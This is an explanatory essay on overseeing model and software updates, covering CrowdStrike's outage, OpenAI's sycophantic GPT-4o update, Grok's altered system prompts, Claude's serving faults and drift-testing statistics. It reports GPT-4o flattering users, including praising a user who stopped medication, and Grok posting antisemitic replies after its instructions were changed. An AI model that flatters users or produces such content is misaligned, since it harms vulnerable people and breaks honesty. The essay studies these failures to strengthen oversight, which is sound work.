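| 10% | 850,000 | 0:30 | 2:00 |
| 50% | 4.25 million | 1:00 | 4:00 |
| 100% | 8.5 million | 1:30 | 6:00 |

If CrowdStrike had again needed 78 minutes to stop the release, the two-hour waits would have limited the damage to 85,000 machines. With 30-minute waits, the file would have reached 4.25 million. A small first stage helps only if the wait is longer than the time needed to notice a problem and stop the release. Noticing might also take longer when 85,000 machines crash instead of millions, unless the developer has automatic monitoring. That monitoring has to treat missing reports as a warning, because a crashed machine sends none.

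A larger stage lets the developer detect rarer faults. The July fault hit nearly every machine that received the file, so a stage of a hundred machines would have revealed it. Suppose instead that a fault crashes 1 machine in 10,000, and that 1 in 1,000 crashes on an ordinary day for other reasons. In a first stage of 85,000 machines, the fault adds 8 or 9 crashes in a day to the usual 85. Nobody would notice, because the standard deviation is about 9. At 850,000 machines, it adds 85 to the usual 850, which is nearly three standard deviations and should raise an alarm.

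A longer wait can partly make up for a smaller stage. If a fault occurs at random, watching 8,500 machines for 20 hours provides as much evidence as watching 85,000 for two. But a two-hour wait will miss a memory leak that takes three days to cause a crash, or an error that appears only when a company closes its monthly accounts, no matter how many machines are watched.

Which machines receive an update first also matters. Customers who volunteer for early releases tend to use test systems, as Meyers recommended, and these may not run the specialised software found in an operating theatre. Cloudflare now releases some changes to its free customers first, which protects its most critical customers but may miss faults that only those customers would encounter.

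AI updates are harder to stage because a wrong answer is rarely as obvious as a crash. If the insurer gave a new version 1% of its 10,000 daily actions, the fault that affects 1 action in 20,000 would occur in that group about once every 200 days. The first stage would limit the harm but provide almost no evidence of the fault.

### Updating the monitor

Customers relied on Falcon to detect bad behaviour on their machines, but Falcon itself failed, and its privileges made the failure worse. Meyers defended kernel access, arguing that attackers try to disable security tools and that a sensor must be able to detect this, but he agreed with Swalwell that a crash outside the kernel would have been confined to one application. A monitor for an AI system may also need unusual powers, such as blocking payments, and a bad update can then stop the insurer's whole business.

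The CrowdStrike crash was obvious, but other failures are harder to notice. In Cloudflare's November outage, customers on an older version of its routing software saw no errors, but the bot-detection model gave all their traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many genuine visitors. If the scores had erred in the other direction, bots would have got through while the websites seemed to work normally.

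A deployer can look for this kind of quiet failure by running the old and new monitors on the same actions. If the old version flags 300 of yesterday's 10,000 claims decisions and the new one flags 120, then before switching, staff can read the cases that only one version flagged. The comparison puts no claimant at risk, but the old version must still be available.

The deployer also has to decide in advance what happens if the monitor breaks. By May 2026 Cloudflare had changed its systems so that they keep the last working configuration when they cannot read a new one. If there is no old configuration to use, the bot filter lets traffic through without a score. That is reasonable for a website, where a few extra bots matter less than an outage. An insurer might prefer to hold large payments until the monitor works again.

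### The objection from speed

Security companies send out settings quickly because attackers move quickly. Meyers (2024) argues in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* that an attack on one customer supplies information that can protect all the others. Every hour an update waits in a queue leaves those others exposed. Cloudflare gives the same reason for refreshing its bot filter every few minutes. On this view, a gate that delays updates also harms customers, though that harm is harder to count than crashed computers.

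A rough calculation shows how strong the objection is. Meyers testified that CrowdStrike had used its validator for over a decade and released 10 to 12 content updates every day. Ten years at that rate would make about 40,000 updates, with one outage of this kind. The outage crashed 8.5 million machines, an average of about 210 per update. With the two-hour waits in the table, the average machine would receive each update 4.8 hours late. If that delay let attackers into more than about 210 extra machines per update, staging would have done more harm than good, even if a break-in were no worse than a crash. Nobody at the hearing estimated the number of extra break-ins, and a single outage is a poor basis for estimating how often outages happen. But long waits for every update could quite possibly have harmed customers more than the outage did.

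The case for short waits still holds despite this calculation. The sensor crashed at the next relevant notification from Windows, so running the update on a small group of machines for ten minutes would probably have revealed the fault. Faults that can disable millions of machines within an hour tend to appear quickly, and a ten-minute delay gives attackers about one-thirtieth of the extra time that the 4.8-hour average does.

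Short stages require an automatic stop. In November, Cloudflare's automated test detected the problem within three minutes, but engineers took nearly three hours to stop distributing the faulty files, partly because they first suspected an attack. A staged release can stop as soon as an alarm goes off, before anyone understands the cause.

The July update was not obviously urgent either, since it was meant to gather data on *possible* new attack techniques. CrowdStrike had exempted all files of one type, urgent or not, when it could have reserved the fast route for updates that needed it. An emergency route might require a stated reason from a named person, a few minutes of testing on the company's own machines, and a review the next day. The update would lapse unless the reviewers approved it.

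Emergency routes can fail as well. Cloudflare (2025) reports a second outage, on 5 December 2025, which began as engineers were rushing out protection against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They released the protection in stages, but when an internal testing tool could not handle the change, they turned the tool off with a kill switch that reached the whole network within seconds. Nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before, and it exposed an old bug that disrupted 28% of the company's web traffic for about 25 minutes. The engineers had followed their written procedure. Using a kill switch also updates the system, so its owners need to test it before an emergency.

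### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike's main remedy is to release content updates in stages, starting on its own machines and checking the results before each wider release. Swalwell pointed out that Symantec, another security company, began releasing updates incrementally after a faulty one crashed customers' computers in 2007. CrowdStrike also tests every new rule, checks that the number of inputs matches, and has stopped the sensor from reading past the end of the list. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that sensors can detect repeated crashes and put the machine into safe mode without human help.

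Customers can now set different schedules for test systems, workstations and critical machines, or pin content to a particular version. A hospital could update its office computers first and those in its operating theatres last. CrowdStrike still intends to release content as often as threats require, and Meyers warned that customers who wait will lack the latest protection. He said the company could not override a customer's choice, even if a threat was serious, so customers who pin a version must keep track of the updates they are missing.

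## ChatGPT in April 2025: an update that passed its developer's tests

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter its users. ChatGPT kept running normally, so the failure was less obvious than CrowdStrike's, which stopped computers from working. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* cites a CNN report of a user who wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, to which the model replied that it was proud of them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites Bloomberg's account of another user who, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations and received one that celebrated hunger. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines this behaviour, called sycophancy, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

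OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. OpenAI was describing its own mistake, but the accounts are unusually specific about how it decided the update was ready.

### A reward for pleasing users

Between GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 and the end of April 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, the company takes a base model and trains it to imitate good sample answers. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves.

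The April update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while user ratings score them 5 and 9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. If ratings started with no weight and two changes each added 20 percentage points, each change would look harmless when tested alone, but together they would make the model flatter users.

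OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user may give a thumbs-up to an answer and later regret following it, but the rating would not reflect that.

### What the checks measured

OpenAI put the finished update through the checks it used for every new version of the model.

| Check | What it covered | Result in April 2025 |
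|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
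| A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, discourages flattery. Some of its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The testers who had doubts were mostly worried about the model's tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

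OpenAI then had to decide whether good test results outweighed a few people's unease. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision was understandable, since a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. But the trial was a poor check on this change, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then used users' ratings to judge the result. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, it raises the model's score in both training and the trial.

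A larger trial would not have helped. Suppose users had preferred the new version in 52% of 10,000 comparisons. That is four standard errors above an even split, so OpenAI could be confident that users liked the new version better. Even a million comparisons would only have made it more confident of that preference, without showing whether the answers were good for users.

### Three days to notice, one to reverse

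OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and spent the next two days watching how people used the model. Meanwhile, users posted screenshots of ChatGPT applauding dangerous decisions, and these quickly became a joke online, according to BusinessGhana's *Why ChatGPT became too sycophantic*. On Sunday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the problem. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, which didn't require a new model. On Monday it began returning everyone to the earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

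The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If 1 in 10,000 of them asked about stopping a medicine or skipping meals in a given week, that would be 50,000 people.

As at FireEye, people found the fault by watching what the system did, not by checking the update. But ChatGPT is unusually easy to watch in this way because so many people can compare their conversations in public. Claimants who write to the insurer's claims system see only their own letters. A model inclined to agree with people might also accept claimants' accounts of the damage too readily, and few claimants report being overpaid.

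### What OpenAI promised

In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its other evaluations, including its tests of whether models follow the Model Spec. It would also let users volunteer to try an early "alpha" version of some updates and report problems before the general release. OpenAI had not announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it promised to announce even subtle updates from then on, along with their known limitations. In its first account, it had also promised users a choice of default personalities.

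Some results were visible by 2026. ypyl (2026) mentions in *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 let users adjust the tone of responses, which comes close to a choice of personalities. Testing had also moved closer to ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took conversations representative of recent GPT-5.2 Thinking traffic and removed details that could identify users. It then had the new model write a new final answer to each conversation and labelled the answers automatically.

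OpenAI cautions that traffic changes over time and that it cannot fully reconstruct the setting of each conversation. In its earlier research, the method could predict whether a problem would become much more common, so it may miss smaller increases. The labels also cover only properties that someone thought to include, so the method would have caught the April fault only if flattery had been one of them.

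OpenAI's promise to block launches matters most and is the hardest to check. Outsiders never see the versions the company holds back, so they cannot tell whether it has stopped bad updates or has had none to stop.

### How much scrutiny for which update?

The Future Society wants larger updates to get more scrutiny. It studied 143 changelogs that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI published between October 2023 and January 2025, about nine a month. The group sorted the updates into eight types and compared each type with the sources of systemic risk named in the EU's AI Act and the accompanying code of practice. It counted new features, stronger capabilities and wider distribution as possible increases in risk.

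*Proportional oversight* therefore found that 61.1% of updates could raise systemic risk by classifying the updates, without testing the models for harm. The kinds of update that it would subject to a full risk assessment include a longer output limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the arrival of the Gemini app on iPhones, which most people would find much less alarming than the phrase "systemic risk" suggests. The share of updates that focused on safety, 4.8%, doesn't measure developers' effort on safety, because an update with another main purpose may include safety work. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 143, so the researchers may have counted individual changes within changelogs.

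A more serious limit is that developers write the changelogs. Silent updates do not appear in them, and OpenAI admitted that its release notes had contained too little about its changes to GPT-4o.

The workload under The Future Society's proposal looks manageable. If 61.1% of the updates had needed a full assessment, each developer would have had about one a month. Slowing updates down would delay improvements, since the updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate than the original releases on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning. The proposal follows the EU code's treatment of derived models, under which a developer does not have to start its assessment from scratch if it neither adds capabilities nor weakens safeguards.

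The GPT-4o update, like CrowdStrike's July file, is an awkward case for this scheme. It brought no striking new capability or new platform, and OpenAI considered it subtle, so it might well have qualified for a light check. The proposal's supporters recognise that change is hard to define and measure, and they also recommend standard documentation for all changes and continued monitoring of how updates affect behaviour.

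A developer can decide how closely to examine an update by giving the old and new versions the same prompts and counting how often their answers differ. A high count would send the update for a full assessment, whatever the developer expected. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) used this measure, which they call mismatch, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, an early study of how commercial models drift. The dispute over their results shows how much the count depends on the choice of prompts.

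### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The study compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. For its first draft, the researchers asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. All of them were, and the share of correct answers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described this as a complete reversal.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the model's behaviour had changed but its ability had not. They tested 500 composite numbers (products of smaller numbers) and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Neither version usually did the arithmetic. The March version listed the possible divisors and then, without trying them, said that none worked. In their explanation, a model acquires its abilities in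 the long, expensive first phase of training, and developers then regularly adjust its behaviour through cheaper fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues revised the study in October 2023 to include 500 composite numbers. Accuracy then fell by less, from 84.0% to 51.1%. Their breakdown of the answers implies the following scores.

| GPT-4 version | Primes correct | Composites correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
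| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The 70.4% is compatible with the claim that the March version was guessing. About two-thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5, so a model could score nearly 70.4% by calling those numbers composite and all others prime. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors to rule out this shortcut, so their reading fits both sets of results.

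The model had changed in other ways too. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, its average answer was 638 characters long in March and about 4 in June, because the newer version usually gave only its final answer. It answered 97.6% of opinion-survey questions in March and 23.4% in June, but it improved from 1.2% to 37.8% on questions that required combining several facts. GPT-3.5, the cheaper model, got better at the prime-number task over the same three months.

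A company whose product depends on a model's old answers has little reason to care whether the model's ability or its behaviour has changed. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this, pointing out that software built on the model might break. The flattering version of GPT-4o had also changed mainly in behaviour, so tests of its maths or coding ability were unlikely to reveal the flattery.

### Staying on one version

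Chen and colleagues could make their comparison because OpenAI kept both versions available through its API, which other software uses to send requests to a model. In June 2023, amid complaints about declining quality, OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick said that models in the API did not change without notice, but Willison (2023) noted that this assurance did not mention ChatGPT. The same distinction applied in April 2025, when OpenAI released the flattering update in ChatGPT. A business whose software was set to use the August or November 2024 version of GPT-4o through the API presumably did not receive it.

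By late 2026, pinning was common, but the terms varied. The table compares the terms set by OpenAI, Anthropic (in *Model IDs and versioning* and *Model deprecations*) and Google.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names to pin | Dated versions, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Every full model ID, with or without a date | "Stable" names, which "usually don't change" |
| Names that can move | Chat variants ending in "latest" | Short aliases of models before generation 4.6 | "Latest" aliases, after two weeks' notice by email |
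| Minimum notice of retirement | Six months, three for specialised variants, possibly two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models | Two weeks for previews |

A deployer can easily mistake an alias for a fixed version, or the reverse, because their names can look alike. On Anthropic's own API, claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias that pointed to the newest dated version, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed version.

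Pinning a model version also leaves parts of the system open to change. Anthropic does not change the weights or configuration behind a model ID, but it may change the safety classifiers, the method of choosing each next word and the software that routes requests. It warns that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, and advises customers who notice a difference to suspect these changes first.

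Developers eventually retire pinned versions. Anthropic gave customers six months' notice before retiring Claude 2 in July 2025, but only 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5, which it is due to retire in January 2027. OpenAI told customers on 14 October 2026 that it would close the dated versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, and OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires less. Sixty days is enough for the insurer to run a large acceptance test on archived claims. If it had only two weeks, its reviewers could check 2,800 new decisions at their usual 200 a day, slightly fewer than the 3,000 behind its original failure bound, and they would have no time left to deal with any problems they found.

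How a provider handles requests after a pin ends matters as much as the notice it gives. When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail with an error. Google has sometimes sent them to a newer model instead. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026, and on 8 October it began routing requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An error would stop the insurer's claims system, and somebody would look into it that morning. Automatic routing would keep claims moving, but on a version the insurer may never have tested. An error is probably better for a system that pays out money.

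People who use the consumer apps usually can't pin a version. An app may let them choose a model by name, but the developer decides which version that name refers to, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o's repeatedly. The apps also tend to drop old models sooner than the API does. ChatGPT lost GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, eleven months before the model was due to leave the API. According to Hong's *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was to leave Anthropic's app on 15 May. The API kept it until 30 November. Anthropic says it retires old models because running them takes computing capacity. Consumers also have no contract or acceptance test that depends on one version.

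One argument for denying consumers a choice of model version is safety. OpenAI could return everyone to the earlier GPT-4o because nobody had pinned the flattering one, and the people most attached to the flattery might have been the last to give it up. When users later campaigned to keep GPT-4o, one critic argued that the campaign was evidence of the problem, since the model had become so good at catering to people's preferences (VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*). OpenAI could still give consumers a record of what changed and when, which would take no extra computing capacity. Willison complained in July 2023 that the lack of release notes might be the biggest story in the dispute over GPT-4.

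### If outputs are what matter, why not just test outputs?

An update can harm people only through what the model produces, so it seems that a developer or deployer who tests the outputs thoroughly doesn't need to examine the change itself. OpenAI did test the April update's outputs and still released a bad model, but a defender of output testing can fairly reply that the tests were merely incomplete. The flattery could be measured in the model's answers, and OpenAI's main technical remedy was to add more output tests.

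Measuring the model's sycophancy would have taken little effort. A tester could put the same question to the model twice, with the user leaning towards opposite answers, and count how often the model sides with the user both times. If the old version did so in 10% of cases and the new one in 20%, 500 pairs of questions would show a difference of more than four standard errors. The hard part was thinking of the test, since nobody can write one for every way a model might go wrong.

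A description of the change can point to the right test, as with the insurer's flood exclusions. Anyone who knew that OpenAI had begun rewarding ChatGPT for thumbs-up ratings had an obvious reason to test for flattery, because people tend to approve of those who agree with them. OpenAI's staff had this information and still ran no such test, so having the description is not enough. Somebody has to be responsible for asking what each change is likely to break and adding a test for it before release.

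Output tests also don't settle who decides whether to release an update. The hands-on testers felt that something was wrong, so one of the output tests worked, loosely speaking. But they could not stop the release, and the company that wanted to ship the update also weighed the evidence against it. More tests would not have changed that, but a rule letting the testers delay a launch while somebody investigated their doubts might have.

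The insurer is in a weaker position than OpenAI's staff were. If it has pinned a version, it can compare the old and new models on archived claims, as it would compare two versions of its monitor. It might then find a fault that nobody had identified in advance. But it will not know about a change to the reward signals unless the developer discloses it, and OpenAI disclosed its change only after the rollback.

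## Grok and Claude: changes made without a new model

The version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users was a newly trained model, but changes to a system prompt or to serving settings can also cause trouble. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had three such incidents in 2025 with Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Anthropic had three faults that year in the servers behind Claude. In the spring of 2026, it made three changes to its programming tool, Claude Code, that users noticed as a loss of quality, and as in the earlier cases, the models kept their names.

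### Three Grok incidents

In February 2025 users of X found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had added the line, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). xAI removed it once people pointed it out, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes the restriction as brief. Babuschkin's comments leave it unclear whether anyone reviewed the change. He wished the employee had asked before releasing it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), but eWeek reports that he also said code reviewers had missed it. If so, the edit went through some kind of review, and a second person let it pass.

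The second incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. For several hours, the account brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and said that whoever made it had circumvented the existing review of prompt changes, but did not name the person or say when it reversed the edit. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and have a team on duty around the clock to handle bad answers that automated systems missed.

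The third incident came less than two months later. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code that prepares Grok's instructions, accidentally restoring a set of old instructions. These told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, to reply like a human, and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and tried removing parts of the instructions until they found the lines responsible. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account. The company later deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

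By xAI's own timings, its staff disabled the account at 3 p.m. (16 hours after 11 p.m.), at least three hours after they noticed the problem. They could have stopped the replies before they knew the cause, as engineers can with a staged release. Publishing the prompts had not helped either. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that the line about political correctness had never appeared in the GitHub prompt history. xAI's staff copied prompts there by hand, and he suggested that the release process publish them automatically.

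### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means that no one person can both write a change and release it. Accountants have long applied the same rule to payments, so that the clerk who requests one cannot also approve it. For a system prompt, one employee proposes an edit and a second reads and approves it. The release software then checks that the writer and approver are different people, and installs exactly the text the second employee approved.

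The rule works only if there is no other way to change the live prompt. xAI already had a review process in May, and somebody got around it. To prevent that, a company can give only the release software the credentials to change the live system, so that employees can't change it directly. It can also have a separate program compare the live prompt with the approved one every minute and set off an alarm if they differ. This would have detected the May edit at about 3:16.

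Separation of duties would have helped less in the other two incidents. If reviewers did miss the February edit, a second person had already failed to stop it. A reviewer might approve a trusted colleague's one-line change without thinking about its political meaning. xAI described the July change as an ordinary update, and anyone who reviewed it may have read only the altered code, which need not have contained the old instructions. Reviewers would have been more likely to catch the problem if they had seen the complete text Grok would receive before and after the update, because the offensive lines would have appeared as additions.

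The rule also gives the public much less protection from a company than it gives the company from its employees, because an owner can tell two people to make a change as easily as one. Babuschkin said that Musk had no part in the February edit, and there is no evidence that he ordered the one in May, but outsiders could not use an internal approval record to settle whether he was involved, because they cannot see it.

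Publishing the prompts partly achieves that. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed the prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and the Grok account on X among those xAI had made public by November 2025, and found no such transparency at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) shows successive edits to the "Ask Grok" prompt within one week, which suggests how often a reader would have to check for changes.

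Even so, outsiders may have to infer a change from the answers. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a test in which researchers repeatedly gave Grok 4 a prompt based on ethnonationalist pseudo-science and recorded scores for how far it endorsed the material. In October 2025, the scores from Grok's website ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33. Two weeks later, they were all between 70 and 75. The mean score through the API was 24.8 both times. xAI documented no change, though on 7 November Musk reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts. The researchers conclude that xAI changed the website's configuration. That seems likely, since a new model would probably have affected the API too, but they could not confirm it.

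### Faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and also offers it through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in August and early September 2025, none of which involved a new model.

The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the misrouting, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had far more, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

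The other two faults began in late August. One was a wrong setting on some servers, which occasionally produced out-of-place characters, such as Thai or Chinese in an English answer. The other arose when new code for choosing each next word exposed an old bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs for the chip. This second fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly some requests to other models.

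Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic started to investigate late that month, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent, and published its full explanation on 17 September, about six weeks after the first complaints. On 9 September, *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quoted an earlier notice stating that the longest fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and had got worse from 29 August. "A small percentage" was accurate for most of August but an odd description of the hour when the fault affected 16% of those requests.

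The delay had several causes. The early complaints looked like the usual variation in users' feedback. Anthropic's own evaluations did not show the loss of quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect this evidence of the system's behaviour with the traffic change it had made that day.

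These faults expose a gap in any rule that requires developers to disclose updates. For weeks Anthropic could not have disclosed the loss of quality, because it did not know quality had dropped. It could have published a log of every routing and configuration change, but customers would have had to search that log for the one entry that mattered. Chishti and colleagues cite the faults in support of their gate for updates, but a test that runs only when a new version arrives would never have run. The deployer therefore also has to keep testing the version it already uses.

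### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, the changes were to the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code to three such changes, which also affected two related products. The API was unaffected, so a business that called Claude through its own software would have seen no difference.

| Change | Live in 2026 | What went wrong | Why Anthropic released it |
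|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium, to shorten waits | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | Tests showed only slightly lower intelligence for much shorter waits |
| Older reasoning deleted when a user returned after an hour's break | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive | The change passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test |
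| System prompt limits of 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in final answers | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell | Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline |

Anthropic announced the change to reasoning effort in a dialog box, and after the first complaints it added notices explaining how to switch back. Most users kept the new default anyway. The complaints persuaded Anthropic to reverse the change.

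InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the confusion to changes that reached different users on different schedules. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March but at first could not tell them from normal variation. Neither its tests nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems, partly because not all employees were using the public version. Two unrelated experiments also made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce, and the engineers needed more than a week to confirm its cause. Anthropic published a detailed explanation on 23 April, after most of the harm had occurred. Fortune (2026) reports that the company rejected criticism of its openness, saying that it had documented the causes in full.

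To understand the effect of the word limits, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans to add a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make Claude less capable, and to have more employees use the public version. CrowdStrike similarly began to treat settings more like code after its outage.

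Anthropic also had two of its own models review the code containing the reasoning bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. So the reviewers of the original change may have lacked both a good enough tool and enough context.

### Running the same test every week

Abraham and Bucknall scored developers on what they disclose after release. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points out of 37, while Anthropic got 20 and xAI 15. The simplest way for a deployer to notice silent updates itself is to give the model the same test questions on a schedule, mark the answers and look for a fall in the score.

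Suppose the insurer has a set of archived claims with known correct decisions. Last month the system decided 92% of them correctly, and this week it decides 88% correctly. To judge whether chance could explain the fall, the insurer divides it by its standard error, the typical size of a difference that arises by luck alone. With n independent claims in each run, the result is

z = (0.92 − 0.88) / √((0.92 × 0.08 + 0.88 × 0.12) / n)

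With 400 claims per run, z is about 1.9. An unchanged system would produce a difference at least that large about once in 17 comparisons, so the fall could well be due to chance. With 1,000 claims per run, z is about 3.0, and the insurer should investigate, because chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in 360 comparisons.

The schedule matters too, because each run can produce a false alarm. If the insurer runs the test weekly and investigates whenever z is above 2 or below −2, it should expect two or three false alarms a year. With a threshold of 3, it should expect one about every seven years, but it would miss more real changes.

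The insurer can detect smaller changes with 400 claims by using the same claims each time and counting how many decisions changed. A fall from 92% to 88% means 16 fewer correct decisions. If 20 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, z for this paired comparison is 16/√24, or about 3.3. That is strong evidence of a change, although the same fall could be put down to chance if each test used different claims.

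Models often answer the same question differently when asked twice, so the insurer also needs to know how much its results vary when the model hasn't changed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) recommends first comparing two samples from the same model. He notes that Chen and colleagues found that versions of ChatGPT gave different answers to the same question in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. At 7%, 28 of the insurer's 400 decisions would change between runs without any update. Kaplan also recommends that testers who find no change report how large a change they could have missed.

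Anthropic's misrouting fault shows how large the test set may need to be. Suppose misrouted requests were 10 percentage points less accurate than the rest. When 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, overall accuracy would have fallen by 1.6 points, and a customer starting from 92% would have needed about 2,500 questions per run for z to reach 2. In early August, when only 0.8% were misrouted, accuracy would have fallen by 0.08 points, and the customer would have needed more than 900,000 questions per run. A test set could plausibly have caught the fault at its worst, but would have been very unlikely to catch it in the first three weeks.

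### Comparing two samples of answers

A tester can also compare two samples of answers to the same prompts, from two sources or from one source at two dates, without grading the answers. The tester measures how different the two samples are. Then a program mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and measures the difference again, perhaps a thousand times. If hardly any of the random splits differ as much as the original samples, the two samples probably came from different systems.

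Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this method to commercial services that run open models. They could compare the text of each service's answers with the original model's because Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test had a median chance of 77.4% of detecting the kinds of alteration they tried.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found weaknesses in the test. When providers secretly substituted a compressed version of a model, which is cheaper to run, the chance of detection for smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, little better than raising alarms at random. Differences in serving software could also make an honest provider fail. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the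 service. The tester ranks that answer among many from a trusted copy of the model. If the service is running the same model, the answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so answers that cluster at one end suggest a different model. A provider is less likely to recognise this test because it never sees the same prompt repeated. But the tester needs a trusted copy, so the test can't be used on closed models such as Claude.

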